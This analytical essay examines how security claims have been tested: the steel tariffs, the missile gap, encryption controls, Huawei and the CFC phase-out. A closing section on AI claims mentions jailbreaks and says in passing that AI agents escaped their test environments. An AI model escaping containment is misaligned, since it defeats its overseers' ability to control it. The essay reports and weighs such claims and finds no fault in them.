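The Defense Department reached much the same conclusion about its own supply in its *Response to Steel and Aluminum Policy Recommendations*, a memo to Ross. The Secretary of Defense put military need at about three per cent of American production for each metal, and did not believe Commerce's findings affected the ability of defence programmes to get the metal they required. He nevertheless agreed that imports "based on unfair trading practices" impair national security, because such practices erode the industrial base. He worried about the effect on allies, preferred targeted tariffs to global ones, and advised holding off on aluminium.

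These positions are consistent if security means more than military supply. The statement about supply deserves more weight than the agreement that followed it, because a cabinet member gains little by undercutting a colleague's case for one of the President's priorities. His department does, however, have its own interest in keeping allies happy.

Commerce had a better argument than the military's own need for steel. No company could afford to run a modern mill on defence orders alone, so the military depends on mills that sell mostly to car makers and builders. The Congressional Research Service's *Commerce Determines Steel and Aluminum Imports Threaten to Impair National Security* recounts steel executives making the same point, that the same plants and workers make both military and civilian products. On this view, the three per cent figure shows that the military can get steel today,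 but not whether the mills will still exist in fifteen years.

Commerce needed to show that imports would shrink the industry below what the country needs. It pointed to ten basic oxygen furnace plants, which make steel mainly from iron ore, that had closed or gone idle since 2000, and to a 35 per cent fall in steel jobs since 1998. But output would still have had to fall by about 30 per cent to drop below military and critical needs combined. The bureau's most pessimistic forecast includes a fall that large. If foreign producers built half of the new capacity they were planning, and its steel reached the United States, American mills would run at under half of capacity, producing less than 57 million tons. With demand unchanged, imports would have to rise by about 70 per cent for that to happen. The forecast is coherent, but it is a worst case, and the argument for a threat depends on something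 close to it.

### Eighty per cent of what?

The bureau did not size its remedy to any of these needs. It asked what would let mills run at 80 per cent of capacity, the rate it thought they needed to stay profitable and keep investing. For that figure it relied on an investors' website and the industry's own benchmark. Eighty per cent of capacity is 90.6 million tons, and a trade model indicated that imports would have to fall by 37 per cent, to 22.7 million tons, to get there. The bureau offered the President three ways to do it:

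- a tariff of 24 per cent on steel from every country;
- a quota holding every country to 63 per cent of its 2017 shipments;
- a tariff of 53 per cent on twelve countries, including China, Russia, Brazil and South Korea, with everyone else held to 2017 levels.

A profitability target makes sense if the danger is unprofitable mills. It also lets any struggling industry with a few military customers ask for the same protection, with a tariff whose size depends on the industry's finances.

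Trump set tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, and World Trade Organization panels later ruled against them. The exemptions are more revealing than the rates. The bureau had warned that exempting one country would require a higher tariff on the others, since total imports had to fall by a fixed amount. Australia got an exemption with no quota. Canada and Mexico got a temporary one, which the administration linked to renegotiating the North American trade agreement, and lost it on 1 June 2018. A trade deal with a neighbour does not remove a danger to steel supply. The statute does allow negotiation, but the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 Investigations* (2021) describes Trump as also using the law to gain bargaining leverage by suggesting tariffs on other goods.

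In his second term Trump ended the country exemptions and raised most rates to 50 per cent. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum* (2026) reports that steel imports fell by 21 per cent in value in 2025. Canada's share of those imports fell from 23 to 18 per cent, so a good part of the reduction was in steel from the supplier least likely to cut America off.

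### The same industry in 2001

In 2001, two members of Congress from iron-mining districts, James Oberstar and Bart Stupak, asked for an investigation of iron ore and semi-finished steel imports. Commerce found no threat, even though it took account of the military's higher needs after the attacks of 11 September (Williams, *2001 Section 232 Results on Iron Ore & Semi-Finished Steel*). Its reasoning followed the third question in the list above. The imports came from reliable foreign sources, so they would not threaten security even if the country depended on them.

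The two reports differ partly because they covered different imports. Semi-finished imports were about seven per cent of consumption in 2001, while all steel imports were above 30 per cent in 2017, and the later investigation covered many more products. The reports also interpreted the law differently. Ross's 2018 report rejected the idea that reliable suppliers rule out a threat, on the ground that Congress had told officials to consider the effect of imports and said nothing about where they came from. The 2001 report had asked whether imports "fundamentally" threatened to impair security, and the 2018 report dropped "fundamentally" because the word is not in the statute.

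If an ally's steel counts as a security threat because it takes sales from domestic mills, the test no longer depends on where the steel comes from, and a finding of a threat becomes much harder to avoid.

### The record from 1962 to 2026

| Period | Completed investigations | Found a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1962–2016 | 25, plus one that the petitioner withdrew | 9 |
| 2017–2020 | 7 | 6 |
| 2021–2024 | 1 | 1 |
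| 2025 to October 2026 | at least 10 | at least 10 |

Before Trump took office, 26 investigations had produced nine findings of a threat, and presidents had acted on six of them. Eight of the nine findings concerned oil. The other concerned machine tools, and President Reagan responded by persuading foreign producers to limit their exports. According to the research service's 2018 list of cases, companies and trade associations requested 15 investigations, three of which found a threat. The executive branch started ten, six of which found a threat. Makers of ball bearings, gears, plastics machinery and ceramic packages for computer chips all failed to obtain a finding.

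The Congressional Research Service counted 13 new investigations in Trump's second term up to September 2026. Nine were complete, and all nine found a threat to national security. The goods included copper, lorries, medicines and lumber, and the lumber tariffs cover kitchen cabinets. In late October the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026) added those goods to the list.

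Some of this change must reflect real conditions. The Biden administration's one case concerned the permanent magnets used in motors and weapons, and China dominates their production. But the wider definition makes a threat easier to find, and a president can press the department, as Trump did when he told Ross to move quickly the day after Ross opened the steel case. A Commerce Secretary who opens an investigation because the President wants a tariff is unlikely to report that imports pose no threat. The old process turned down most applicants, so a finding of a threat was useful evidence that one existed. Since 2017 the department has found a threat in at least 17 of 18 cases, so a finding is now much weaker evidence, and a reader has to check the numbers.

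Getting the numbers can take a while. Commerce must publish the unclassified parts of each report, but the law sets no deadline. After a 2018–19 investigation of car imports, Congress passed a law ordering publication within 30 days, but the report was not released until 2021, under the Biden administration.

### Watches and oil

The old cases also show that a security claim can be assessed with the wrong measure. In the 1950s American makers of jewelled watches argued that their workers would be needed in wartime to make fuses and timing instruments, and that Swiss imports were destroying those skills. President Eisenhower raised watch duties in 1954. The argument depended on the workers' skills much more than on the watches, so the useful figures were how many precision workers a war would require and how many of them other trades could supply. A security investigation of watch imports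 that President Johnson requested in 1965 found no threat.

Oil easily passes the first question, since neither an army nor an economy can run without it. President Eisenhower imposed mandatory import quotas in 1959, and they lasted until 1973, when President Nixon replaced them with licence fees. But a quota on foreign oil makes a country use up its own reserves faster, and critics called the policy "drain America first". The quotas exempted oil that arrived overland, which was sensible because submarines could not attack it on the way. Importers responded by landing Mexican oil at Brownsville, Texas, then trucking it into Mexico and back so that it qualified for the exemption.

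In 1989 the US Commerce Department found that oil imports threatened security, but it advised against tariffs or quotas because in the long run they would "impair rather than enhance national security". It recommended steps to raise domestic production and secure supplies instead.

### Imported chips

On the four questions, the security case is much stronger for semiconductors than for steel. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the January proclamation that followed Commerce's report, estimates that the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about ten per cent of the chips it requires. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and China claims Taiwan. A new chip factory takes years to build. The proclamation gives no figure for the military's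 share of consumption, which would help in judging whether a few secure factories would be enough, but the case that the dependence is dangerous holds without it.

The measure is harder to reconcile with the finding. The proclamation put a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow set of advanced chips, then exempted those bound for American data centres, research, start-ups, public bodies, repairs, and consumer and civil industrial uses. That leaves chips not intended for use in the United States, such as those passing through on their way to China, according to *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, a client note from the law firm White & Case. The exempted chips leave the country as dependent on foreign factories as any other foreign chips do, so the tariff does almost nothing to reduce the dependence that justified it.

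The administration answers that this was only a first phase. The proclamation foresees broader tariffs later, with relief for companies that invest in American production, and the prospect of those tariffs may already be influencing where firms build. In September 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would not pay and that others should expect to, as The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reported. Broader tariffs with relief for domestic investment fit the security threat much better than the first phase does.

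It also has powerful opponents. A trade association whose members include some of the largest data-centre owners estimated that ending their exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year. Commerce owed the President a review of the data-centre chip market by 1 July, but it was still unpublished in late August (Stan, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, 2026). The government has moved faster on polysilicon, a raw material for chips and solar panels that comes mostly from China. In August it set price floors and a 15 per cent tariff on products made from polysilicon (CNA, *Trump unveils trade actions to compete with China on solar and chips*, 2026).

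### Where the arithmetic misleads

The steel figures depended heavily on the definition of security. Military need was three per cent of output, while critical industries took 31 per cent of steel consumption in the 2001 report and 49 per cent in the 2018 one. Part of that rise may be real, but between the two reports the Commerce Department also replaced a list of 28 critical industries with one of 16 broad sectors. A claim that a good is vital to "national security needs" is therefore hard to judge without knowing which list its percentage is based on.

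Peacetime shares can also hide how much steel a war would require. The bureau warned that in an emergency mills could increase production "by 146 percent", against 152 per cent in the Vietnam era and 210 in the Second World War. These figures look like levels mislabelled as increases. Mills were using 68 per cent of their emergency capacity, so full use would bring output to about 146 per cent of its current level, a rise of 46 per cent. The current figure is still the lowest of the three after this correction, but growth rates are a poor guide because the Second World War figure starts from 1938, a slump year. In 1944, at the peak of the war, American mills made about 81 million metric tons, roughly what they made in 2017 with more than a quarter of their capacity idle. A planner would want an estimate of how much steel a future war would consume.

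The need to raise output quickly in an emergency also counts against the tariff. At 2017 levels, mills could raise output by 38 per cent before reaching capacity, but at the bureau's target of 80 per cent utilisation they could raise it by only 25 per cent. The bureau could fairly reply that idle mills eventually close, and that building a replacement for a basic oxygen furnace takes more than a year. Its case then depends on how many mills would close without a tariff, and it redacted part of its discussion of that question.

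The most serious weakness is that total output can look adequate even when an essential item has only one domestic maker. In 2018 AK Steel, which was heavily in debt, was the last American producer of the electrical steel used in power transformers. The military had no domestic source for the steel in its trucks' tyre rods. Neither fact shows up in a table of total tonnage, and either could matter more in a crisis than the 36 million tons of imports. Applying the four questions to each product would address this, but it requires data that companies often treat as secret.

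Closing a narrow gap like this seldom requires a tariff on a whole industry. Makers of ferroalloys, the additives that harden steel, petitioned for import protection in 1981. The investigation found no threat to national security, but Reagan still accepted a ten-year programme to turn ore in the national defence stockpile into the alloys needed in a war.

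## How four earlier technology disputes were settled

Anyone can check whether the armed forces are short of steel, because the government publishes the tonnages. Disputes about new technology can rarely be settled with published figures, because the facts may be secret or the argument may be about something that has not happened yet. Four older disputes of this kind have run long enough that we can tell who was right, or at least why one side prevailed.

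### The missile gap, 1957–61

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched the first two artificial satellites that autumn. For the next four years American officers, politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in these weapons. The Secretary of Defense testified in 1959 that the Soviets could soon have three times as many as the United States. According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, the comparison was between planned American missiles and "prospective" Soviet ones, so the claim was a forecast from the start.

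The Air Force stood to gain, since it operated the bombers and most of the missiles that Congress would buy in response. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an in-house CIA history, describes Air Force generals publicly challenging President Eisenhower's defence policy, with support from Senators Stuart Symington, Henry Jackson, Lyndon Johnson and John Kennedy. All four senators were Democrats and Eisenhower was a Republican. Kennedy campaigned on the gap when he won the presidency in 1960. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gained too. In February 1959 he boasted that his country had begun mass production of the missiles, and by June CIA analysts had accepted this as fact.

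The evidence was thin because American U-2 spy planes had photographed only parts of the Soviet Union, so analysts relied heavily on counting test flights. A panel of engineers and officers under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had expected 20 to 30 tests between November 1958 and July 1959. When it met in August, it learned of only 15 and concluded that the Soviets were working at a "deliberate" pace. Two CIA analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, asked American contractors what a large missile programme involves and worked out that the Soviets would need up to 500,000 construction workers. Nobody had seen any sign of them. An interagency group then reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range.

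The Air Force replied that the intelligence agencies were looking in the wrong places. Nobody could refute this while the flights had left so much of the country unphotographed. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected sites, which ended the flights. The table compares the forecasts the agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have.

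| Middle of | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| 1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| 1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

An interest in bigger budgets cannot explain most of this error. The CIA did not buy missiles, yet the joint forecast it helped write was at least 35 times too high for mid-1961. The analysts had assumed that the Soviets would deploy the missile they kept testing. But Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better model, because the missile was cumbersome and its fuel could not stay in the tank for long.

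Disagreements between agencies show their interests more clearly. In August 1960 the Air Force predicted 700 missiles by mid-1963, the CIA's director favoured 400, and the Army and Navy thought 200. The estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say "supported the short-term interests of the individual services." Low figures suited the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, but their figures were also the closest to the truth.

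Satellite photographs settled the matter. The first usable ones came back in August 1960, and by the following summer better ones had revealed two launch complexes. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, also told his handlers that the gap was a hoax. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. A footnote to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records that the Air Force's intelligence chief still dissented and put the figure at about 50. The Soviet threat was real, however, because the photographs also confirmed the estimate that about 250 to 300 medium-range launchers were in place, most of them within reach of Europe.

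### Encryption exports in the 1990s

The American dispute over encryption ended without a count like the one that settled the missile gap dispute. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments once had nearly all the expertise, but by the early 1990s banks, software companies and ordinary computer users wanted strong encryption too. The US government controlled encryption exports under Cold War rules for munitions, as Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* describes. Officials said that if strong encryption spread, intelligence agencies could no longer read foreign messages and police would lose access to criminals' conversations.

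Software makers wanted the controls lifted because foreign customers would buy encryption elsewhere. The agencies wanted to keep their access to other people's communications because their usefulness depended on it. Neither side could easily check the other's claims, because the agencies' best evidence was classified and the companies were estimating sales they had not made.

In 1982 Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, called the demand that the government justify its secrecy in public "circular and unreasonable". He argued that the details of why something must stay secret are often more sensitive than the thing itself. This is sometimes true, but it leaves the public unable to tell a good secret reason from a bad one.

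Congress asked for an independent study in 1993, and the National Research Council published it in 1996 as *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. The council, part of the national academies that advise the US government on science, appointed 16 people to the study. They included a retired official of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange messages securely. Others came from telephone and computer companies, although the council excluded anyone with a direct and substantial financial stake in the outcome. The Defense and Commerce departments paid for the work, and the law required the NSA to cooperate fully.

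Thirteen of the 16 had security clearances and received classified briefings. They agreed that the secret details mattered to officials making immediate decisions in particular cases, but that people could debate the general policy well without them. An official dealing with one country needs to know what its spies are doing, while someone designing export rules only needs to know that there will always be some friendly countries and some hostile ones.

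The committee admitted that it could not prove the agencies had told it everything, but it had two reasons to think they had. Several members already knew the agencies' classified work and heard nothing that contradicted their experience. The agencies also had "every motivation and self-interest to make the best possible case", so it would be hard for them to claim later that they had withheld a stronger argument.

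That second reason treats the agencies' stake as evidence that they presented their best facts. The same stake gave them a motive to leave out facts that hurt their case, but any the committee missed would have strengthened its recommendation to loosen controls. The committee's reasoning would be less reliable if an agency had a secret so sensitive that it would rather lose the argument than share it, even with people who have clearances.

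The National Research Council accepted that the agencies had a legitimate need for information and that criminals and hostile states would use encryption, but it rejected the idea that controls could prevent this in the long run. Export rules could slow the spread of products but not contain knowledge, so the committee thought wide use of encryption was inevitable, and it thought the benefits outweighed the harms. The controls also weakened security, because they made strong products harder to obtain inside the United States, where businesses needed protection from thieves and foreign spies.

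The committee thought American companies had much more to gain from using encryption in their own business than from selling it, so the lost sales were a smaller part of the case than the software makers implied.

Late in 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export controls. In January 2000 his administration let companies sell retail products with strong encryption to most of the world after a one-time review. The committee was only one influence on these changes, since companies were also lobbying and cryptographers had challenged the rules in court. The public never learned how much intelligence the agencies lost, and estimates of the companies' lost sales remained guesses. The government gave way on the question of whether controls would work, but neither side changed its view of the harm.

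### Huawei in British networks

Britain tried something more ambitious with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. British phone companies used Huawei's equipment widely, and some officials in Britain and the United States feared that the Chinese government could use it to spy or to shut networks down. Huawei had sales to protect, and its few competitors would gain from a ban. The US government wanted to hold back a leading Chinese technology company. British ministers had reason to play down the danger, because excluding Huawei would slow the building of new networks. The MP Gillian Keegan, setting out the government's case for acting against Huawei anyway, noted that only one other suitable supplier for full-fibre broadband was large enough.

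Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), an inspection centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010 under an arrangement with the government. Huawei owned the centre, but its roughly 40 staff needed the same vetting as members of the intelligence services. An oversight board supervised it from 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Accountants checked every year that the inspectors could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

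Huawei owned the centre that inspected its equipment, so critics could reasonably have expected lenient findings. In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board judged that the risks had been "sufficiently mitigated". The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) offered only "limited assurance" and described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. The whole board, including Huawei's own executive, agreed the 2020 report, so it is hard to dismiss as an attack by a commercial rival.

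Inspectors found ordinary but serious defects: default passwords, old software that no longer had its maker's normal support, and basic coding errors in parts of the system that outsiders could reach. While fixing one set of critical flaws in broadband equipment, Huawei introduced another major problem. Four British operators were using five different versions of its 5G base station, so the inspectors had to examine each separately. They reported many more flaws in 2019 than the year before, but the NCSC attributed the increase to better inspection and some especially poor components, and did not conclude that the products were getting worse.

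The inspectors also checked whether the software running on the equipment matched the source code they had reviewed, because a supplier could show them clean code and ship something else. By the end of 2019 they had confirmed the match for eight versions of Huawei products.

The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. This answered the question most people were asking about Huawei, but it did not fully clear the company. Any capable attacker could exploit the flaws, so the Chinese government would not have needed Huawei to plant a back door.

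Inspecting Huawei's code also could not show how the company would respond to a future order from the Chinese government. The NCSC (2020) had always treated Huawei as a "high risk vendor", partly because a 2017 Chinese intelligence law meant Beijing could order it to harm Britain.

In January 2020 the NCSC therefore advised operators to limit the damage such an order could do. It recommended keeping high-risk suppliers out of the core of their networks and away from sensitive sites, using them for no more than 35 per cent of the rest of a 5G or full-fibre network, and never using two such suppliers in one network. The cap was a compromise, because depending heavily on one remaining supplier is also a security risk.

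Six months later the government went much further. It banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and required them to remove what they had by the end of 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The decision followed a change in American rules, not any new wrongdoing found by inspectors. In May 2020 the United States had barred companies around the world from using American technology to make Huawei-designed chips without a licence. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other chips, or build them with new and untested tools. The NCSC judged that gaining confidence in the resulting equipment would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. The rule also seemed to prevent Huawei from sending products to its own inspection centre, which was under American sanctions because it belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary.

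The United States, which had a stake in the dispute, had thus changed the facts on which Britain's decision rested. *UK bans Huawei starting with 5G and Europe may follow*, a note by the law firm Freshfields, concluded that the American rule largely drove the timing of the ban. Britain still had a genuine security reason, because the whole arrangement depended on being able to inspect Huawei's equipment. But the ban is not evidence of whether Beijing would ever have given the order, and people who cite it as proof that Huawei was spying are mistaken.

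### DuPont and the ozone layer

The danger from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) was real, and a large company that had denied it later profited from the remedy. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and the American chemical company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone, the gas that shields the earth from harmful ultraviolet radiation. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss from CFCs.

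DuPont at first benefited from doubt about whether CFCs damaged the ozone layer. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) quotes a spokesman as saying that CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. The company also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. Johnson Wax and other consumer-goods firms abandoned CFC sprays anyway, and American regulators then banned most of them, which left chemical makers with too many factories and flat prices. When the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss from 16 per cent to between two and four, political pressure faded, and DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes.

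In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by 2000. In early 1988 DuPont was still telling American senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. That March a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, by up to six per cent in winter. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

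The profit explanation is that CFCs had become a cheap commodity with poor margins, while substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few companies had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay the higher price while CFCs were still on sale. On this account, only governments could create the new market, and only an international agreement would hold European rivals to the same limits. Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting alliance between companies and environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy", which is similar to Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists".

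But they do not think profit explains everything. In the summer of 1986 DuPont's own scientists found that in almost every scenario they modelled, continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone. The company's environmental manager also believed strict American regulation was coming unless the industry acted. If he was right, DuPont was choosing between kinds of regulation, and profit better explains why the company preferred an international treaty than why it stopped resisting.

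Expiring patents are a popular but poor explanation for DuPont's turn against CFCs in 1986. Smith (1998), in a study of the company's ethics, dates the expiry to the 1940s, four decades before the change of policy. DuPont officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents played no part, though the officials had an interest in saying so.

Smith does find plenty of self-interest in what DuPont did. CFCs were only two per cent of its sales, so it had little to lose. Until the treaty assured it of a market for substitutes, it spent less than half its usual proportion of sales on researching them. It was still making CFCs in 1995, two decades after its promise, and said that customers and the US government had asked it to.

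DuPont says it followed the science. One manager testified that nobody discussed the financial effect during the week of the 1988 decision. The testimony may well be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe point out that the important choice came in 1986, when officials fully understood the commercial consequences.

Not every result favored DuPont, which shows that a company expecting to gain from a rule can misjudge how much. Congress taxed the windfall profits from restricted supply and limited some of the substitutes, which also damaged ozone, though less. Electronics manufacturers, among DuPont's most profitable customers, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them.

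The profit motive mainly helps explain how quickly the world acted. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, calls the protocol a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers and contrasts it with the much slower phase-out of methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone. DuPont's reasons for changing sides did not affect the atmospheric measurements showing that CFCs were destroying ozone. Scientists have since documented that the ozone layer is healing.

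### Facts and forecasts

People could settle parts of these disputes by direct observation. Satellites could photograph launchers, inspectors could read Huawei's code, and aircraft could measure chlorine compounds over Antarctica. Nobody could observe in advance what a government or company would do, or what a technology would make possible.

Better spying does not always help with such questions, because spies cannot discover a decision that has not been made. The American agencies that counted Soviet launchers in September 1961 declined to forecast numbers beyond mid-1963, partly because they thought there was a good chance Soviet leaders had not made up their own minds.

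Present facts can limit some forecasts more than others. The same analysts thought the Soviets might add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963, but only if they began a large construction programme within the next year, which American intelligence would probably detect. Launch sites take time to build, so the absence of construction rules out a sudden increase. Inlow's missing construction workers were evidence of the same kind. Forecasters can often say what should already be visible if they are right, as the Hyland panel did when it predicted a number of tests.

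Promises and motives are much harder to observe. Huawei could have behaved perfectly for 20 years and then obeyed an order from the Chinese government. The NCSC responded by limiting what such an order could achieve, which made sense whether or not one ever came.

Insisting on inspectable facts also has a drawback. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists still disagreed about what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and strong evidence linking it to chlorine arrived just afterwards. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so waiting until everyone could see the damage would have led to much more of it.

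Most claims about AI contain both a fact and a forecast, as these examples show.

| Claim | What people can check now | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak exposes a model's hacking abilities | Whether the jailbreak works | Whether criminals would do serious harm with it |
| Publishing a model helps attackers | What the model can do without its safeguards | What attackers do with it, and how well defenders adapt |
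| China will overtake the United States in AI by 2030 | How today's models compare | How fast each country improves |
| A supplier that restricts military use endangers operations | What the contract and software allow | Whether the supplier would interfere in a war |
| AI systems will escape human control | Whether today's agents break out of tests | Whether much more capable ones will, and whether people could stop them |

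The measures companies and officials ask for usually depend on the last column. An export ban or a pause in development is meant to prevent something that has not happened yet, so a successful test of a current model only partly supports the case for it. A failed test does not refute that case, because the next model may be much better.

Later events can show whether an AI forecast was right or wrong. OpenAI found no strong evidence of the misuse it had feared from GPT-2. AI agents got out of their test environments, as researchers had warned.

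Large data centres, like the Soviet launch sites, take a long time to build and are hard to hide, so outsiders can estimate, within rough limits, how much computing power a country will have next year. They have much less evidence for predicting what a lab's next model will be able to do, or how the lab will behave once it has that model.

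## How trade panels and courts test a security justification

Judges usually ask whether a conflict exists, whether officials gave their real reason, and whether the measure could conceivably help. They seldom try to decide whether a forecast danger will come true. Panels at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which hear disputes between governments, use a different method from American courts. Two security claims that the US government made against Anthropic in 2026 show what can be learned from each method.

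### Russia's transit restrictions

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a government break its trade promises for the sake of security. Article XXI allows any action "which it considers necessary" to protect "essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or is taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations". Governments have long disagreed about whether the words "which it considers" also let a government decide for itself that one of these conditions is met. If they do, a government can justify any tariff by citing security.

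The first WTO ruling on the question came in April 2019, in a case called Russia – Traffic in Transit. Ukraine complained that Russia was keeping Ukrainian lorries and trains from crossing its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and other Central Asian markets. Russia replied that it had invoked Article XXI and that the panel therefore had no power to look further. The United States, though not a party, agreed with Russia. The panel did not, and *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, a trade-law blog post from the day of the ruling, quotes the steps it followed instead:

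1. Decide whether there is an emergency, as a matter of fact. The panel counted armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, and "general instability engulfing or surrounding a state".
2. Check that the government has described the security interest at stake in enough detail to show that it is genuine. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more detail it owes.
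3. Check that it is acting in good faith. A government may not escape its obligations by "re-labelling trade interests" as security interests.
4. Ask whether the measure is at least plausible as protection for that interest.

The panel decided the first step for itself and tested good faith mainly through the second and fourth steps. It let the government judge necessity, so Russia did not have to show that no milder measure would have worked. Plausibility is also a much looser standard than Floyd's match test, which compares the declared threat with every action justified by it.

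The panel accepted Russia's security justification. It found that Russia's relations with Ukraine had amounted to an emergency since 2014, and said that it did not matter which country had caused it. Russia had hardly described its security interest, but the panel found the description "minimally satisfactory" because a country next to a war has obvious reasons to worry about its border. The panel also found that the restrictions on Ukrainian traffic were not so remote from the conflict as to be implausible as security measures.

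A government can still fail the plausibility step. In 2020 another panel applied the same method to Saudi Arabia, which had broken off relations with Qatar and was doing nothing about a pirate broadcaster that stole sports coverage from a Qatari network. The panel accepted that keeping the network from hiring Saudi lawyers plausibly served the policy of ending contact with Qatar, but it found no plausible connection between that policy and the refusal to prosecute the pirates.

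### The steel tariffs before a panel

China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a case against Trump's steel and aluminium tariffs, and panels ruled for all four in December 2022. The United States had exceeded the maximum tariffs it had agreed to and had treated some countries better than others. It again argued that no panel could review a security decision, and it pointed to global excess capacity in steel. The panels answered that an emergency in international relations has to involve serious or critical tension, and that the excess capacity did not amount to one.

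The tariffs therefore failed at the first step. The panels never had to decide whether the tariffs plausibly protected American security, so the rulings don't address Commerce's main argument, that the military depends on mills that survive on sales to civilian customers. The 2019 blog post had predicted that American military operations abroad would easily count as an emergency, but that the United States would struggle to connect the tariffs with them.

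Requiring an emergency first makes it hard for a government to disguise ordinary protection as security, but it also excludes some sincere worries. A country's mills can close over twenty years, without any crisis along the way, until none are left to supply a war. A government that sincerely fears this can still fail the test.

The United States rejected the rulings and appealed in January 2023, but the WTO's Appellate Body had been unable to hear a case since December 2019. It needs three members to hear a case, and the United States, which accused it of exceeding its powers, had blocked new appointments until too few were left. WTO members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so "appealing into the void", as lawyers call it, leaves the ruling without legal force indefinitely. Even an adopted ruling would only have allowed the four countries to retaliate with tariffs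 of their own, and some governments had already done so.

### Contrived reasons in American law

American courts can ask whether the reason an official gave was the real one. The leading case is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Commerce Secretary who also ran the steel investigation, wanted the 2020 census to ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the question to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal records showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, that his staff had looked for an agency to request it, and that the Justice Department had at first shown no interest.

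The Supreme Court held that Ross had the power to add the question and enough evidence to justify doing so. But it sent the decision back to him, by five votes to four, because the voting-rights reason seemed contrived. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials must give "genuine justifications for important decisions", which the courts and the public can examine. The administration dropped the question the following month.

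This rule against pretext is narrow. Officials may have political motives alongside the reason they give, and they may start with a preferred answer. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the administration had plainly wanted to end an asylum programme, but the Supreme Court accepted its decision to do so, partly because the department had spent six weeks reconsidering the matter. Courts look for a series of odd circumstances that the official reason cannot explain.

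Courts also defer to the government on security, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or lose access to American app stores. The government argued that China could use the app to collect data on its 170 million American users and to secretly influence what they saw. The second reason raised a free speech problem because it concerned the content of the videos. The justices upheld the law on the first reason, concluding that Congress would have passed it for that reason alone. TikTok objected that other companies collect similar data, and the justices replied that Congress does not have to address every source of a danger at once.

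In TikTok v. Garland, the Supreme Court gave substantial weight to predictions by Congress and the executive about what China might do. Those predictions were more than bare assertions, since officials had spent years negotiating with ByteDance and briefing Congress. The Court ruled on 17 January 2025. Three days later President Trump took office and suspended enforcement, and he extended the suspension several times that year. The Court had judged the law as Congress wrote it, so it could not consider how urgent the next administration would find the threat.

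### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

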